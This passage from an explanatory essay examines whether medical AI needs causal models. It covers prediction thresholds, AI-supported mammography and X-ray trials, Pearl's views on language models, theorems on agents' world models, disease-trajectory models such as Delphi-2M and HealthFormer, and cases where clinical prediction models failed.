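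They estimate that reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year. It would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived through the year. Even with a useful prediction, someone must still judge whether avoiding one futile operation justifies delaying nearly four others.

The researchers also needed some causal knowledge to treat this as a prediction problem. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. They checked for signs that the riskiest patients had more to gain from surgery, such as more visits to doctors about joint pain, and found none. Whether prediction is enough for a decision, as it is for taking an umbrella, is therefore a causal question, though often an easy one.

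### When to give an antibiotic

This is usually easy for diagnosis, because a treatment that starts today can't change which disease the patient had this morning. Suppose a patient has a fever that may come from a bacterial infection. Trials have shown that an antibiotic lowers the risk of a serious complication from 12% to 2% in people with the infection and doesn't help anyone else. It also causes an equally serious side effect in 2% of people who take it, whether or not they have the infection.

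For an infected patient, the net benefit B is 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points. For an uninfected patient, the harm H is 2 points. If the posterior probability of infection is p, the doctor should treat when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means when:

p > H / (B + H) = 2 / (8 + 2) = 0.2

| Probability of infection | Serious harms per 100 patients without the drug | Serious harms per 100 patients with the drug |
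|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.20 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.35 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

Once the doctor knows the treatment threshold, the only uncertainty left is the probability that the patient is infected, and predicting it better reduces harm. Suppose a doctor would treat all of 200 patients who each have a 0.35 probability of infection. A swab is positive in 90% of infected patients and 20% of the others. It will be negative in 111 of the 200, and only seven of those have the infection, a probability of about 0.06. If the doctor withholds the drug from these 111, about 2.2 fewer patients have a side effect and 0.7 more have a complication. The same reasoning applies to a program that reads X-rays, because the doctor needs to know how reliably the result goes along with infection, but not why.

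The 12% and the two figures of 2% come from trials, so the decision as a whole still depends on level 2 knowledge. The threshold also assumes that the infections the program finds are like the ones in the trials. If the program found many mild infections that would have cleared without treatment, the antibiotic might prevent only four complications per 100 infected patients instead of ten. The threshold would then be 2/4, or 0.5, and the patient with a probability of 0.35 would be better off without the drug.

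### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence from practice comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with the help of Transpara, a commercial program. Transpara gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10.

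*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results on interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

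| | With the program | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

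Radiologists using the program found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms, 772 against 765. The result for interval cancers is weaker than AusDoc's headline suggests. The rate was 12% lower with the program, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers showed that the rate was not more than 20% higher, as they had set out to do, but they did not show that it fell.

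It is also unclear how many of the extra cancers needed to be found. Judging by the rates, there were about 82 interval cancers with the program and 93 without it, which brings the total diagnosed to about 420 with the program and 355 without it. Random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal at the start. Chance may explain part of the gap of 65. The rest would be cancers that were found early, or that would never have troubled the woman, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It is somewhat reassuring that 53 of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were invasive, and that about half of the others were high grade.

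Transpara's score is an association between patterns in an image and cancer. Random assignment is an intervention, so the trial could estimate the effect of using the program. It estimated P(cancer found | do(reading with the program)) at 6.4 per 1,000 and P(cancer found | do(standard reading)) at 5.0 per 1,000. A health service needs to know this effect before it changes how its radiologists work. Estimating it did not require a causal graph of breast cancer. This approach appeals to those who think prediction is enough, because developers can build the most accurate predictor they can and then use a trial to test the effect of using it.

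Other mammography studies had broadly similar results, although the effect depends on how radiologists use the program. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish-style comparison, ScreenTrustCAD, in which a program reading alone found about as many cancers as standard reading. In a 2026 Nature Medicine study that cancer.fr summarizes, no radiologist read the mammograms that a program had classified as low risk. Detection rose by 15% and the workload fell by 64%, but recalls also rose by 15%, more than the researchers had been prepared to accept.

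### A faster queue for chest X-rays

A program can also give doctors useful information without changing what happens to patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at five hospital trusts in England. A program looked for abnormalities in chest X-rays that family doctors had requested. On randomly chosen days, it also moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays.

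The median wait for a report was 34 hours on days with prioritization and 47 hours on days without. But the median time to a CT scan, the more detailed scan that usually comes next, was 53 days in both cases. The median time to a diagnosis of lung cancer was 44 days with prioritization and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Doctors could see the program's findings on all days, so the trial tested whether reordering the queue helped, not whether the findings did.

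Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals had too little capacity to report X-rays at once and arrange the next tests. In an earlier study by some of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Knowing sooner which X-rays look suspicious can evidently help a great deal, but only if the hospital can act on it, and testing the program's accuracy would not have shown this.

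Such trials are still rare. Of the 21 studies in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, only one was a randomized trial and none measured patients' health outcomes. Outside radiology, Sánchez reports a trial in which a program that pointed out growths during colonoscopy raised the share of patients found to have at least one precancerous growth from 40% to 55%. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* reports a trial of a program for reading heart scans that enrolled 2,341 patients with suspected coronary disease. The trial did not meet its main target, which concerned how well doctors chose patients for an invasive test of the arteries.

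### Where prediction stops

The antibiotic example worked because trials had already measured the drug's benefits and harms. Without those trials, the doctor could know the probability of infection exactly and still have no threshold to compare it with. Hernán and colleagues make the same point about heart failure. A program may correctly identify patients who will probably die within five years, but this doesn't show whether a heart transplant would be better for them than drugs. An earlier hospital stay may be one of the program's best predictors of death, but that doesn't mean refusing to admit patients would save lives. Wilkinson and colleagues think machine learning could transform diagnosis, but they doubt it can find the best treatment for each patient, because the records show only what happened under the treatment each patient got.

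An accurate prediction of a patient's outcome can even do harm if doctors treat it as advice. Suppose 40% of frail patients survive a year after a certain operation, and a program correctly predicts this. If surgeons then operate only on people with a better than even chance of surviving the year, frail patients no longer have the operation, and only 20% of them survive. This seems to confirm the program's low estimate, although 20 more of every 100 frail patients now die within the year. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* therefore argues that people who develop and monitor such models should look at how treatment and patients' outcomes change before they look at predictive accuracy. The joint-replacement proposal would carry the same risk if surgery helped frail patients live longer, for instance by getting them moving again.

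Deciding whether a drug caused a symptom is harder still, because changing the label no longer helps. Doctors can often find out whether angina explained a patient's pain by examining the arteries and treating them. But suppose 5% of patients who take an antibiotic develop a rash, compared with 3% of similar patients who don't. The drug causes some of the rashes, but those may look exactly like the others. Doctors could label each rash as due to the drug or not, and a program could learn to predict those labels very accurately, but it would be reproducing the doctors' opinions, including any mistakes.

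Doctors also have to decide which of several correct findings to act on. Suppose screening finds a small breast tumor in an 80-year-old woman with heart failure. She has both diseases, and estimating the probability of either more accurately wouldn't settle whether a surgeon should remove the tumor. That depends partly on how long she is likely to live, which a program could predict as Kleinberg and colleagues did. It also depends on how the tumor would develop if left untreated. Medical records contain little evidence of that, because surgeons remove most tumors that screening finds.

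## The view that learning from text or action gets past the limit

In 2023 Pearl accepted that the limit he had described does not hold for language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. This looks like learning associations between words instead of between symptoms and diseases. But developers can train a language model on the same books and articles in which doctors can read about the rare breast tumors that nobody removed.

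### Pearl's change of mind

In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl, his co-author on *The Book of Why*, whether AI programs were still confined to the level of association, as the book had claimed. Pearl replied that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and that text can contain information from levels 2 and 3. He said he had not taken this possibility into account in his proof.

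The earlier table of 100 patients fits both a drug that raises the recovery rate and a drug that does nothing. Suppose the table came with a note that the patients had tossed coins to decide who took the drug. A reader would then know that the drug works. A program that learns from both the table and the note is not limited to how often drug-taking and recovery occur together, so step 1 of Pearl's argument is false for it.

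Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from the book. A captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. The counterfactual question, at level 3, is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. He would not, because the second rifleman's shot would have killed him. ChatGPT first remarked on the dangers of shooting people. After more prompting, it answered that the prisoner could still have died, and finally that he would have died. Pearl gave the last answer, which included a correct explanation, an A+.

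The grade is a little generous. In *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, an interview recorded in 2024, Pearl told the podcaster Molak that he had kept restating assumptions that already followed from the story, and he called the whole thing an exercise in prompting. The puzzle had also been in print for years. Pearl told Mackenzie that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own and would need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure, but he did not describe a test of this.

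Mackenzie also asked about reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and learns from the results. Pearl placed it at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from many games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, which is knowledge about interventions. But Pearl said it can't infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or about doing two things together. By the same reasoning, a program that had prescribed two blood-pressure drugs only separately could not predict their combined effect.

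Trial and error alone guarantees nothing about untried actions, so Pearl is right about a program that learns only this way. But chess programs play well in positions new to them because they generalize from similar ones. Success with the two drugs would depend on whether they interact, which can't be determined from the results for each drug alone.

### Copying other people's models

In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (January 2026), Pearl and the podcaster Sam Harris discussed why Pearl thinks language models will not lead to human-level AI. On his account, they summarize models of the world that people have already written down, and do not discover such models from data. For example, a language model gets doctors' interpretations of hospital data on treatments rather than the data themselves, and those doctors already had ideas about how the disease works.

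Pearl had already pointed out, in Communications of the ACM's *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, that language models learn from authors "who already have causal models of the world". He told Molak that copying another person's model is different from learning one from data. He thinks that if no single source matches the question, a language model mixes several authors' models into a "salad" of associations, but he admitted that he did not know how the salad works.

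Pearl's remarks from 2023 and 2026 are consistent if the later ones are about where causal knowledge comes from. A language model might know from reading a trial report that a drug works, and still be unable to tell from a table of hospital records whether a new drug works. Pearl conceded the first point in 2023, and the second follows from his original argument. But that argument doesn't limit what a program can do with causal knowledge it has read. If Pearl meant in 2026 that the causal hierarchy itself prevents language models from reasoning well about causes, he was taking back his concession.

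*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea of copying more formally. It describes text as a possible loophole in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because text may already contain the causal assumptions that someone would otherwise have to add. A scientist could infer that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and making some assumptions about the noise. A language model can take the same conclusion from an encyclopedia, but it will also take in any false statements in its sources.

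Zečević and colleagues illustrate the loophole with chocolate and Nobel Prizes. In a simplified version, one coin toss decides whether a country is rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if a second coin lands heads, and wins many prizes if a third does. Poor countries do neither. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate win many prizes, compared with a quarter of all countries. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the overall share of prize-winning countries at a quarter. Records of chocolate and prizes alone can't establish this, but the sentence "wealth is the cause of both" can. A program can observe that sentence, which answers a level 2 question about countries. Zečević and colleagues call a structural causal model "meta" if observing its variables is enough to answer intervention questions about another model.

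Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the answer was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. Language models would then be "causal parrots". They did not prove this. To do so, they would have had to identify the process that put causal statements into the training text and show that the right answers were also the best ones for the training objective, which they thought infeasible or extremely difficult. They tested only whether models answer correctly, and people who reject the conjecture also expect correct answers.

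GPT-4's answers to some of their own questions are hard to reconcile with the strict version of the conjecture. Fifteen questions used made-up words such as "quab" and "wahrg", or unlikely causes such as people walking faster, so no article could have supplied the answers. GPT-4 still got 13 of them right. It had probably picked up the rule for chaining causes from text, as a defender of the conjecture could reply. But a doctor who learned such a rule from a textbook and applied it to a new disease would not be reciting either.

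### Learning to experiment from a book

Pearl's critics at Google DeepMind gave a different example of something a program could learn from text. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether someone could become a scientist just by reading about earlier experiments. They distinguished passive data, which the learner did not collect, from observational data, which is collected without intervening. A trial report is passive data for its readers, but it describes an intervention.

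Suppose a trainee doctor reads many case reports in which doctors stopped a patient's drugs one at a time to find out which was causing a rash. The trainee could pick up the procedure from these reports and, by carrying it out, learn which drug is causing a new patient's rash, even if none of the reports mentioned the drugs that patient takes.

Lampinen and colleagues simulated this. Each round had five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then used what it found to maximize one chosen variable. A second program learned to imitate the expert from recordings. In all the recordings, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, though the two were sometimes correlated.

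The researchers then let the second program act for itself in new graphs where D was an important cause of E. It discovered the connection by experiment and used it, earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the ideal ones more often than those of four simpler rules, including two based on correlations. In a further test with ten variables, five of them relevant, it experimented correctly on combinations of variables that it had never seen anyone test. The method did not work when the program could only watch the new graphs and not intervene in them.

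The language model Chinchilla, which had learned only by predicting text, was also tested on a written game with objects of different colors, shapes and textures. In each game, one of these properties secretly mattered, and the player won by picking the object that was unique in that property. Before choosing, the player could change objects and see which changes earned a reward. The prompt contained four example games, and the property that mattered was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then work out by experiment that the third property mattered in a new game, provided the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

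Pearl wrote in 2018 that a system is stuck at level 1 if it optimizes a property of the data without reference to the world outside the data. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations in the text could supply that reference. Molak asked Pearl about this work in 2024, and Pearl replied with his point about copying. His reply doesn't fully account for the result, because nobody's model contained the causal link from D to E, so the program couldn't have copied it.

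The result is consistent with Pearl's original argument, since the program reached level 2 by intervening. It came from small artificial systems, and Lampinen and colleagues stress that confounding remains a problem for passive learners. In their five-variable simulation, the expert acted on results that the learner could also see. Real doctors often act on things they never write down, such as how ill a patient looks, and a program that imitates their recorded decisions could draw the wrong conclusions from them. Many diagnostic experiments are also impossible or unethical. A doctor can stop a drug to see whether a rash fades, but can't give someone emphysema to see whether chest pain follows.

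### What a robust agent must have learned

Jonathan Richens, who led the Babylon study, later joined Google DeepMind and approached the problem from the other end. Instead of asking what a program can learn from some type of data, he asked what it must already know if it copes well with change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent, a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and prove a theorem under three main assumptions:

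- The agent makes a decision that does not alter the parts of the world on which its payoff depends. Naming a disease is such a decision, because it doesn't change which disease the patient has.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like, so that no single policy is best everywhere.
- The agent does well after every one of a large set of distribution shifts. Each shift fixes a variable at some value, or changes it by a rule that depends only on its current value. Random mixtures of such changes also count. The agent knows which shift has happened but gets no chance to retrain.

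If the agent always makes the best possible decisions, for almost all such tasks its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the payoff, including variables the agent can't observe. If its decisions fall slightly short of the best, they determine an approximate model. The errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the weakest arrows may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such shifts.

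The antibiotic example from the previous section can show how decisions reveal a causal model. A doctor should give the antibiotic if the probability of infection is above 0.2. Suppose an agent making this decision has no test results, so it treats either everyone on a ward or no one. Someone tells the agent that a perfect cure has already reached a random share of the patients, then repeats this with increasing shares. The agent stops treating when the share passes 50%. The probability of infection at that point must be 0.2, so it was 0.4 before anyone was cured.

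Now suppose that everyone on the ward has first been properly fed, and the agent stops treating when the cured share passes 20%. The agent's original probability of infection must then have been 0.25, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Feeding people lowered it from 0.4, so the agent believes malnutrition is a cause of infection. If the agent still stops at 50% after everyone's fever has been brought down, it believes fever is not a cause. An observer can infer both beliefs from when the agent stops treating, without examining its internal workings.

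Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt conclude that any medical AI with the same ability must have learned a similarly accurate causal model.

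Richens and Everitt's result does not contradict the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which concerns what observed data can determine without further assumptions. They assume an agent that makes good decisions after interventions, and those decisions already contain level 2 information. Richens and Everitt place no restriction on how the agent got that information. It might have read textbooks, run experiments or started with correct assumptions.

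Richens and Everitt's theorem also does not imply that training will produce an agent that copes with all these shifts. They state that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data fail to identify. Together with Pearl's argument, this means that hospital records alone, without further assumptions, will usually not be enough to train such an agent. The theorem supports Pearl on that question. It counts against him only if someone builds a system that copes with these shifts without giving it a causal graph, because the system would then have learned one.

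Few real systems need to handle every possible shift, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer of them to have learned only part of the causal model. In simulations with two hidden variables, they still recovered the direction of cause and effect about 90% of the time, even from agents that lost up to 30% of the difference in payoff between the two possible decisions.

### Agents with many goals

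A treatment plan involves many decisions, each of which changes the patient, so it breaks the first of those assumptions. A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers this kind of case. It applies to an agent that has at least two actions and can observe every state of its environment. The number of states is finite, and every state can be reached from every other. The probability of moving between states depends only on the current state and the action, and doesn't change over time.

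Someone gives the agent goals made of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It must only succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, where δ is its failure rate. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that any action leads from one state to another, and the error is limited by:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

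The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so a series of such choices narrows down the probability P. For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error in the estimate is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of 100 steps, and about 0.02 if it can handle 1,000.

Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be worked out from an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action. The theorem also does not cover a program that only labels X-rays, because it does not pursue goals over several steps.

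The probabilities describe what follows when the agent acts, so they are level 2 knowledge, and the agent's competence at acting reveals them. This is again consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. But the probabilities don't amount to a full causal model. Suppose infection and inflammation always change within the same time step. An agent might know exactly how each available drug changes the pair and still not know which of the two causes the other. It could plan treatment perfectly with those drugs but be unable to predict the effect of a new one that acts on inflammation alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

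The main gap in the 2025 theorem was its assumption that an agent observes the whole state of its environment, which doctors never do with a patient. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses this gap. Both results describe what a medical agent would have to know to be competent over long treatments, but neither helps to build one.

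### A language model for diagnoses

Pearl complained to Harris that raw hospital data do not reach language models. Some researchers have since applied the same technology directly to health records. The best-known example is Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues describe in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025). They adapted GPT-2, an early language model, and trained it on the records of 402,799 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Instead of words, Delphi-2M uses codes for more than 1,000 diseases and for death, each with the person's age at the time. It also takes in sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking.

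Given a person's history, Delphi-2M calculates a daily rate for every disease that might come next. A computer then draws the next event and the time until it happens at random, with likelier events drawn more often. It adds the event to the history, recalculates the rates and draws again, until it has simulated one possible future. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible futures for the same person.

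The rates are fairly accurate. If one of two people of the same sex and similar age is about to get a disease, Delphi-2M gives that person the higher risk about 76% of the time on average. The figure is 70% for predictions ten years ahead, and it was 67% when the researchers applied the program, without retraining, to records of 1.9 million Danes. The simulated life stories match the population well but individuals only loosely. In simulations starting from age 60, about 17% of the diagnoses were correct in the first year and fewer than 14% twenty years later. Predictions from age and sex alone were correct 12–13% of the time.

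Some of the patterns Delphi-2M learned reflect the records rather than the diseases. The UK Biobank lacks hospital or family-doctor records for some participants, which affects which diagnoses appear. Partly as a result, for people with any other hospital diagnosis, Delphi-2M predicts eight times the rate of septicemia, a dangerous infection that hospitals usually diagnose. Some of that difference is real, since people who go to hospital are sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues think that some associations of this kind are artifacts of missing data. The association doesn't show that keeping people out of hospital would prevent septicemia.

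The researchers also found that if one disease raised the predicted rate of a second, the second often raised the predicted rate of the first by a similar amount, which is rarely true of causes. They warn against treating the program's predictions as causal relationships that doctors could use to change someone's future health.

### Simulating a treatment

Delphi-2M has no codes for treatments. Its simulated futures reflect whatever care was usual in Britain when the records were made. If doctors gave preventive drugs to most people at high risk of stroke, the predicted stroke rate for such people already includes the drugs' benefit. A doctor who withheld the drugs because the predicted rate was low could raise a patient's risk above that rate.

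Adding a code for each drug doesn't necessarily fix this. The program would estimate P(future | history, drug), while the doctor wants P(future | history, do(drug)). In the earlier hospital example, doctors gave a helpful drug mostly to severely ill patients. If the records didn't include severity, a program trained on them would simulate more deaths whenever someone added the drug.

Including severity would correct this, as in back-door adjustment, but simulation cannot confirm that a patient's history contains everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Longer simulations add another problem because the program must also fill in the prescriptions after the first, and it fills in what doctors usually did. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) therefore separates predicting what will happen to a patient from predicting what would happen under a specified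 treatment rule, and examines what assumptions the second task needs. Another review, *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), warns that programs like these make it easier to produce futures that look plausible but are clinically wrong.

A newer program, HealthFormer, does include treatments. Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*. They trained it on data from more than 15,000 people, with up to 667 kinds of measurement, including blood tests, sleep, diet and medication. To simulate a treatment, they compare the program's predictions for a patient's record with and without the treatment added. They compared these simulations with published randomized trials, using invented groups of patients whose average characteristics matched those in the trials.

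HealthFormer got the direction of change right in all 41 comparisons. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the treatments were mostly well-established ones, and a rule that every treatment improves the measurement would probably have done as well. The sizes are better evidence. In 30 of the 41 comparisons, the predicted change fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. The misses could be large:

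| Treatment and measurement | Predicted change | Change in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, systolic blood pressure | 7.9% | 7.5% |
| Ezetimibe, LDL cholesterol | 18.1% | 18.6% |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 24.7% | 46% |
| High-dose semaglutide, body weight | 8.3% | 14.9% |
| Ramipril, systolic blood pressure | 10.1% | 2.4% |
| Empagliflozin, systolic blood pressure | 9.8% | 3.1% |

Lutsker and colleagues attribute the underestimates mainly to the training data. Few people in the study had changes as large as those in the trials, and the codes for statins do not distinguish strong doses from moderate ones. For drugs such as empagliflozin, which doctors prescribe for diabetes, they suggest that the program counts improvements that merely happened at the same time as effects of the drug. One would expect this error from a program that learns associations. Without the trials, nobody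 could have told from HealthFormer's output that the figure for amlodipine was good and the one for ramipril was four times too high.

The program learned only from people who chose their treatments with their doctors, so its successes still need an explanation. It may have succeeded because the measurements include many of the doctors' reasons. For example, doctors prescribe ezetimibe largely because of a patient's cholesterol, and HealthFormer has the cholesterol reading. If that is why it succeeded, the simulations should be least reliable for treatments that doctors choose for reasons that aren't measured. The comparisons also covered only measurements such as blood pressure and weight, not heart attacks or deaths.

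In a separate test, HealthFormer predicted how 200 people in a nutrition trial would change over six months. When it was given each person's glucose readings, diet logs and interim clinic results from those same six months, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.64 with the actual changes across the main biomarkers. With only the measurements from the start, the average fell to 0.39. The test covered only the treatment people actually received, so it did not show whether HealthFormer could predict what would have happened to them on another diet.

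Lutsker and colleagues say they do not present HealthFormer as a "counterfactual or causal engine". They illustrate the method with a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 160 mg/dL, for whom it predicts 110 with a statin and 175 without. A trial could check the average of such differences across many patients, but not the 65 mg/dL difference for this patient. A doctor could approximate that check for a statin by starting the drug for a few months and then stopping it, but not for surgery to remove a tumor, which can't be reversed.

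## Whether clinical prediction models fail because they are not causal

Hospitals were trying out non-causal prediction models in the 1990s. Some of these models failed, and researchers have traced several of the failures in detail. These cases may offer evidence that medicine needs causal models, but the models failed in different ways.

In a causal error, a model correctly predicts what happens under usual care, and someone uses the prediction to choose different care. In a measurement error, the label or the features don't record what the doctor wants to know. In a deployment error, people use the model in a place or at a point in a patient's care where the patterns it learned no longer hold or help.

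| Failure | Main error | Would a causal model have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk | Causal | It would have exposed the problem, but the records could not supply the right figure |
| An X-ray model recognized the hospital instead of the disease | Deployment | Only partly, and a test at a third hospital was enough to reveal the problem |
| A sepsis alarm relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis | Measurement | Probably, but better labels and attention to timing would have been enough |
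| A prognosis led doctors to withdraw a useful treatment | Causal | Yes, given evidence about similar patients who went untreated |

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Gregory Cooper and colleagues published the comparison in 1997, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project ended.

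Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that uses a weighted sum of the inputs. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

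A less accurate method produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well enough to bring their death rate below that of the others.

Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and that among those with asthma, 5% die with intensive care but 25% would die if they stayed at home. A model trained on the records would give asthma patients a risk of about 5%. A hospital that used this figure to decide whom to send home would choose some of the patients who most needed admission. The hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(home)), which is 25%, rather than the P(death | asthma) that the model estimates.

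The 5% figure is still correct as a prediction of how many patients will die under usual care, which is what an insurer wants to know. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls a pneumonia model with this flaw a good one for health insurers, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

A causal graph would have exposed the problem by including an arrow from asthma to intensive care and another from intensive care to survival. But it would not have supplied the 25%. To estimate that figure, a statistician needs records of asthma patients whom doctors sent home. There were probably few such patients, and doctors presumably sent them home because they looked well.

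Reversing the sign of the asthma rule would also be a guess, because the records show only the combined effect of seeking care sooner and receiving intensive care. Caruana (2017) mentions that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. That habit would still protect them if hospitals changed their admission policy, but the benefit of intensive care would disappear.

The project's researchers decided against testing the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing asthma patients from the training data. They worried more about similar patterns that they hadn't noticed, because nobody could read the networks. For instance, if doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, a network might recommend sending these women home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which let them change the weight on asthma.

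Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used one of the project's datasets again. It covers 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died, and has 46 features for each patient. Their model adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from ten pairs of features. A doctor can view each contribution as a graph and delete or redraw it. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees.

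The new model found the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, doctors treat these patients earlier or more aggressively. Testing the model on held-back patients could not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same kind of care. Finding it took a readable model and someone with causal knowledge of how doctors treat pneumonia, even though nobody wrote that knowledge down as a graph.

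### X-rays that identify the hospital

A model can also fail when nobody changes the treatment. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. They trained a pneumonia-detection network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

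Much of the higher score came from telling the two training hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ignored the images and rated every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk than every NIH patient would have had an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC within each hospital was lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

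Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. But most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

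| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The balanced set produced the worst score on X-rays from the training hospitals and the best on those from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the exact figures in the last column are uncertain, but the scores from the training hospitals were clearly misleading.

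Balancing the pneumonia rate across hospitals makes the shortcut useless, because the hospital no longer helps to predict pneumonia. Someone has to know which variable to balance, and a causal graph that included the hospital would have suggested it. But the researchers found the failure without a graph, by testing the model in Indiana. A graph would also have missed some of these variables. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency ones with perfect accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The researchers learned only afterward that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

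Differences in labeling also explain part of the gap between the hospitals. Zech and colleagues' software labeled a Mount Sinai X-ray as pneumonia even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two institutions.

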